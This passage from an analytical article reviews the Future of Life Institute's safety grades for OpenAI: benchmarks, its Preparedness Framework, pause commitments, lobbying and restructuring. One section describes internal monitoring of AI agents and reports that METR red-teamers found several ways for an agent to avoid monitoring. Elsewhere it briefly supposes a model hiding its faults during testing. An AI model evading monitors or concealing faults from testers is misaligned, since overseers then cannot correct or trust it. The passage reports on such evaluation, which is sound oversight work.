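| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | not tested |
| Meta | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 5.90% |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 | not tested |
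| xAI | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 4.14% |
| Zhipu AI | not tested | not tested | 0.64 | 0.57 | not tested |

Nearly all the differences between companies on HELM Safety come from HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaking. Every company scored at least 0.93 on the other four tests. OpenAI's overall lead over Anthropic was 0.01, too small to mean much, but both companies scored well above the others on HarmBench.

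The other results are less consistent. On TrustLLM, o3 beat only Meta's model and had the lowest truthfulness score of the seven models. In a public contest to manipulate AI agents, attacks on o3 succeeded more often than attacks on Anthropic's model. OpenAI led on AIR-Bench, the other Stanford benchmark, but Anthropic's entry there was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not the newer Claude 4 Opus.

The reviewers must have given a lot of weight to the safety tests when they gave OpenAI a B, because its privacy and watermarking practices were weak. It trained on ordinary users' conversations by default, and it marked AI-generated images only with metadata that anyone can easily remove. The safety tests are evidence that o3 refused harmful requests well, but they miss much of the harm a chatbot can do in long conversations with vulnerable people. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised readers to treat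 benchmark results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture".

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's safety framework, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, got a C. It sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

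SaferAI's rating of 34%, close to Anthropic's and well above Google DeepMind's, comes from 66 criteria in four equally weighted areas. OpenAI got 27% for identifying risks, 34% for analysing them, 36% for treating them and 38% for governance. A selection of the more detailed scores shows where it was strong and weak:

| What SaferAI looked for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
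| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Tests as thorough as a real attacker's efforts | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| A policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Thresholds for securing the model itself | 5% | 43% | 63% |
| A fixed schedule for repeating tests | 0% | 100% | 25% |
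| A culture in which staff speak up | 1% | 90% | 0% |

OpenAI did best on formal oversight. It got 1% for speaking up, even though FLI also praised it for publishing its whistleblowing policy. The two judgements can both be right, since a company can have public rules for raising concerns and employees who are afraid to use them.

The Future of Life Institute attributes the gap between SaferAI's percentages and the panel's grades to the weights the reviewers chose. That can only be part of the explanation, because OpenAI scored no higher than 38% in any of the four areas. Reweighting those areas could not have produced a good score. A reviewer would have had to put most of the weight on a few strong details or apply an easier standard than SaferAI did. The panel liked OpenAI's commitment to publish test results, but concluded that no company's framework could be trusted with high confidence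 to prevent catastrophic risks. It also found that no company had said precisely what would make it pause.

### Pause commitments since 2025

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI's updated framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors".

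At least part of this retreat came before OpenAI received its C. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, already let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so the framework that the Summer 2025 reviewers graded included this exception.

There is a reasonable argument for such an exception, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor without making anyone safer. But if every company's safeguards depend on what the others do, a single careless company can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if several leading companies, including ones in the United States and China, stop together under terms that outsiders can verify. FLI objects that these proposals leave out what would trigger a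 pause, what would end it and who would decide.

Axios points out that several reviewers share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. This may explain some of the harsher language, but the weaker commitments are publicly documented.

The panel's other main objection was that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI in 2026 was to remove that power. The institute also asked for measurable thresholds and a commitment to notify the authorities when a model crosses one, which OpenAI had admitted in the 2025 questionnaire it lacked. The panel nevertheless raised OpenAI's grade for its framework to a C+.

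## The weaknesses that remained, and OpenAI's later grades

OpenAI's worst grade in the Summer 2025 edition was an F in Existential Safety, down from a D− in December 2024. The F reflected a score of 0.67, just below the 0.7 needed for a D−, so at least one reviewer must have given OpenAI something better than an F. Google DeepMind got a D− with 0.77.

The highest grade was a D, which went to Anthropic. A D means a company's strategy "may prevent" catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI, and an F means it either is unlikely to prevent them or increases them. An A requires strong quantitative guarantees.

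### Why OpenAI got an F

The Future of Life Institute attributes the F to OpenAI's deteriorating safety culture. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI had become less focused on safety over the past year and had "lost most of its researchers in this area". The panel also cited high turnover and OpenAI's failure to meet its commitments on Superalignment. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023 to build an AI system that could do alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) about as well as a person, and then use it to align far more capable systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.

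These events explain the low grade better than the fall, since OpenAI disbanded the team about seven months before it received a D− in the first edition. Anthropic's grade in this domain also fell, from D+ to D, and Google DeepMind's fell from D to D−. Part of the decline may therefore come from changes in the grading. FLI had removed an indicator on companies' capability goals and added one on monitoring AI inside the company, where no company had much to show.

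The publication record gives mixed support to the reviewer's complaint. FLI used a count of safety papers relevant to extreme risks, compiled by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 4 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |

OpenAI published less than half as much as either rival. But three papers in five and a half months is close to its 2024 pace, so the count shows no clear decline. It isn't strong evidence against one either, because papers often come out long after the work was done, and minor papers count as much as major ones.

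OpenAI also did less to train outside researchers. It provided one mentor for MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind each provided many. It did offer safety researchers up to $1,000 in free model use, and it launched a $10 million grant programme in 2023.

### No plan with numbers

None of the seven companies had published an estimate of how likely its strategy for controlling AGI was to work. OpenAI's most recent statement of its strategy was a blog post of about 3,000 words, *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It sets out five principles, including layering safeguards and favouring methods that improve as models become more capable. OpenAI also writes that it no longer expects AGI to arrive in a single moment and instead sees its development as continuous, which it says lets it learn from each release.

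If OpenAI is right about this, it has less need for a detailed plan made years in advance. But if progress becomes very fast, or a model hides its faults during testing, OpenAI could learn these lessons too late.

In a comment that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in December 2025, Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asked for proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million, in line with what regulators require of nuclear reactors. Nobody knows how to prove this for current AI systems, so every company would currently fail. FLI itself asked for "a first concrete plan, however imperfect", which is much easier to provide.

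### What the F cost OpenAI

The F had little effect on OpenAI's overall grade. A D, worth 1.0, would have raised its score by only 0.055, to 2.15, still a C. Leaving the domain out would have given OpenAI 2.38, a C+. If every reviewer had given OpenAI a plain F in the domain, worth 0, its score would have been 1.98, a C−.

All six domains count equally, so a company can pass overall even if the panel thinks its strategy is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe from the technology it is trying to build. Readers who think loss of control is the most important risk may want to look at the existential safety grade separately.

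### Monitoring AI inside the company

FLI also looked for safeguards against models that misbehave while a company's own staff are using them, and recorded "None found" for all seven companies.

OpenAI did have a conditional commitment. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards for large-scale internal use once a model reached the "High" level in cybersecurity. It gave examples:

- a second AI that watches what the first one does
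- human approval of the model's actions
- reasoning that people can read and trust
- records that nobody can edit, with routine checks for harmful actions

OpenAI did not commit to any one of these. Google DeepMind had gone slightly further, with an early sketch of a plan to have an automated monitor read its models' reasoning. OpenAI may also have had safeguards that it did not disclose.

Much more is public now. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR, one of the outside evaluators of o3, described a three-week test of the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July 2026. Two researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October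 2026) that it now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

This clearly improves on what OpenAI had disclosed in 2025, though monitoring has limits even when it works. One reviewer for the July 2026 edition argued that "detection is not prevention" and therefore objected to relying on tools for finding problems inside a model.

### Lobbying

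OpenAI got a C− in Governance and Accountability even though it received credit for its whistleblowing policy. Lobbying was one of the main reasons. The Future of Life Institute lists three efforts by OpenAI:

- **The EU's AI Act:** In 2023 OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-4 should face strict obligations only when someone adapts them for a specific use. It also pushed to delay transparency requirements and limit liability.
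- **California's SB 1047:** In 2024 OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. It added that the bill could harm national security by driving research abroad.
- **Federal override of state laws:** In 2025 OpenAI supported a national framework that would override the states' AI laws, because inconsistent rules could slow progress.

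Google and Meta also supported federal override, and Anthropic opposed it. A single national standard would simplify compliance, and a company can favour one without being careless about safety. But the United States had no federal law on the safety of the most advanced AI, so overriding state laws without passing a federal one would have left companies with fewer binding rules.

OpenAI's public position on regulation had also changed. In 2023 Altman urged the Senate to require federal licences and outside audits. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

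Many readers of FLI's summary will conclude that OpenAI lobbied against the RAISE Act, a New York law on advanced AI, but FLI's evidence does not support this. The summary states that the reviewers lowered the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against major safety laws, "including the EU AI Act, SB 1047, and the RAISE Act". FLI's evidence table lists opposition to the RAISE Act only for Google and Meta, and only through industry groups. FLI may have meant that the three companies had opposed these laws between them. The wording probably had little effect on OpenAI's grade, since the reviewers had the table and OpenAI's other lobbying was well documented.

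In July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers objected that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, and had backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month. They also noted its connection to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections).

### The restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 to develop AGI for everyone's benefit without pressure to make a profit. They later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns.

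In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to release the subsidiary from the non-profit's control and turn it into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, arguing that the plan was illegal and would remove important safeguards. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, but that the subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation.

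The reviewers thought the planned change to OpenAI's structure would weaken its commitment to its mission, but they praised Anthropic for being a public benefit corporation. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic also has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and will eventually choose most of its board. But the reviewers were also judging OpenAI by the stricter structure it was leaving, which fits poorly with a scale that is supposed to apply the same standard to every company.

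OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company's shares and appoints its board. Investors' returns are no longer capped. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that the new structure had drawn criticism, but that the reviewers considered it better than a purely for-profit one.

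### System prompts and incident reports

OpenAI got a B in Information Sharing despite two gaps. One was that it kept its system prompts secret. A small change to a system prompt can have large effects. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit by an employee and then published its prompts.

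Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, although the published versions have left out descriptions of some tools. OpenAI could probably do the same easily, but it had not done so by July 2026.

The second gap was in reporting serious incidents to governments. No company in the Summer 2025 edition had a concrete public process for this. Anthropic had at least promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than its standard protections, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk. FLI listed no similar commitment from OpenAI. OpenAI had joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how the companies use it.

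Laws have since filled part of this gap. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This applies to OpenAI, which had opposed such a requirement in SB 1047. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require reports within 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law will take effect at the same time. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

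But a model can cross a risk threshold before it causes any incident, so these laws do not replace the commitment FLI still wants from OpenAI to notify the authorities.

### FLI's recommendations and OpenAI's response

In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI rebuild its lost safety team capacity and show renewed commitment to its original mission. It also recommended that OpenAI keep its non-profit governance strong enough to resist financial pressure.

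Replacing experienced safety researchers takes years, so the first recommendation would take much more than the modest effort FLI had in mind. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI followed it, because the company did not tell FLI how large its safety teams were. OpenAI broadly followed the second recommendation by leaving the non-profit in control.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticisms in any detail. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the December 2025 grades without a comment from OpenAI. Axios's coverage of the July 2026 grades included a reply from the French company Mistral but none from OpenAI. Tegmark's explanation to Kulp was fairly kind to the companies. He said that competition pushes them to release products quickly even when they have good intentions, and that no regulator makes them slow down.

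### The grades of December 2025 and July 2026

FLI has graded OpenAI twice more, in the Winter 2025 edition, released on 2 December 2025, and the Summer 2026 edition, released in July 2026. Cumming (2025) announced the Winter edition on FLI's behalf in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C | B | C+ |
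| Current Harms | B | C− | C |
| Safety Frameworks | C | C+ | C+ |
| Existential Safety | F | D | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | C− | C+ | C |
| Information Sharing | B | B | B− |
| Overall | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |

OpenAI kept second place both times. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited it with assessing a wider range of risks than its competitors, and in more detail. Its rise in Governance and Accountability is harder to interpret, because FLI had moved lobbying back out of that domain and into Information Sharing. As one would expect from this change, Google DeepMind's grade rose in Governance and Accountability and fell in Information Sharing. OpenAI's grade also rose in Governance and Accountability, but it kept its B in Information Sharing.

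The largest change was in Current Harms, where OpenAI fell from the best grade of any company to a C−. FLI told it to do more to prevent suicide and "AI psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbot use), and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. FLI had also dropped two tests of resistance to attacks and added new benchmarks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each fell by one step in this domain and OpenAI fell by four, so a tougher test for every company is unlikely to fully explain OpenAI's drop.

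OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment fell in July 2026, but the company took the lead in that domain because Anthropic's grade fell too. The Future of Life Institute reported that no company had run a trial with human participants to test whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. In Governance and Accountability, reviewers thought OpenAI's treatment of staff did not match its whistleblowing policy, and cited its alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister.

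OpenAI's Existential Safety grade improved to a D+, its best so far. FLI welcomed OpenAI's call for international institutions that could slow AI development when necessary. But the panel still found "no explicit safety strategy" at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and attributed their higher grades to their research and their support for outside researchers. Several reviewers accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it.

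OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. One sentence in the full July report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, but the scorecards in that report, in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary and on its website all give a C.

A drop of 0.03 is so small that, if four people grade each domain, two of them could cause it by each lowering one grade by a third of a letter. Two reviewers had also left the panel since December and one had joined, and FLI had added indicators on real-world incidents and military use. The lower letter is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI's safety practices got worse overall.
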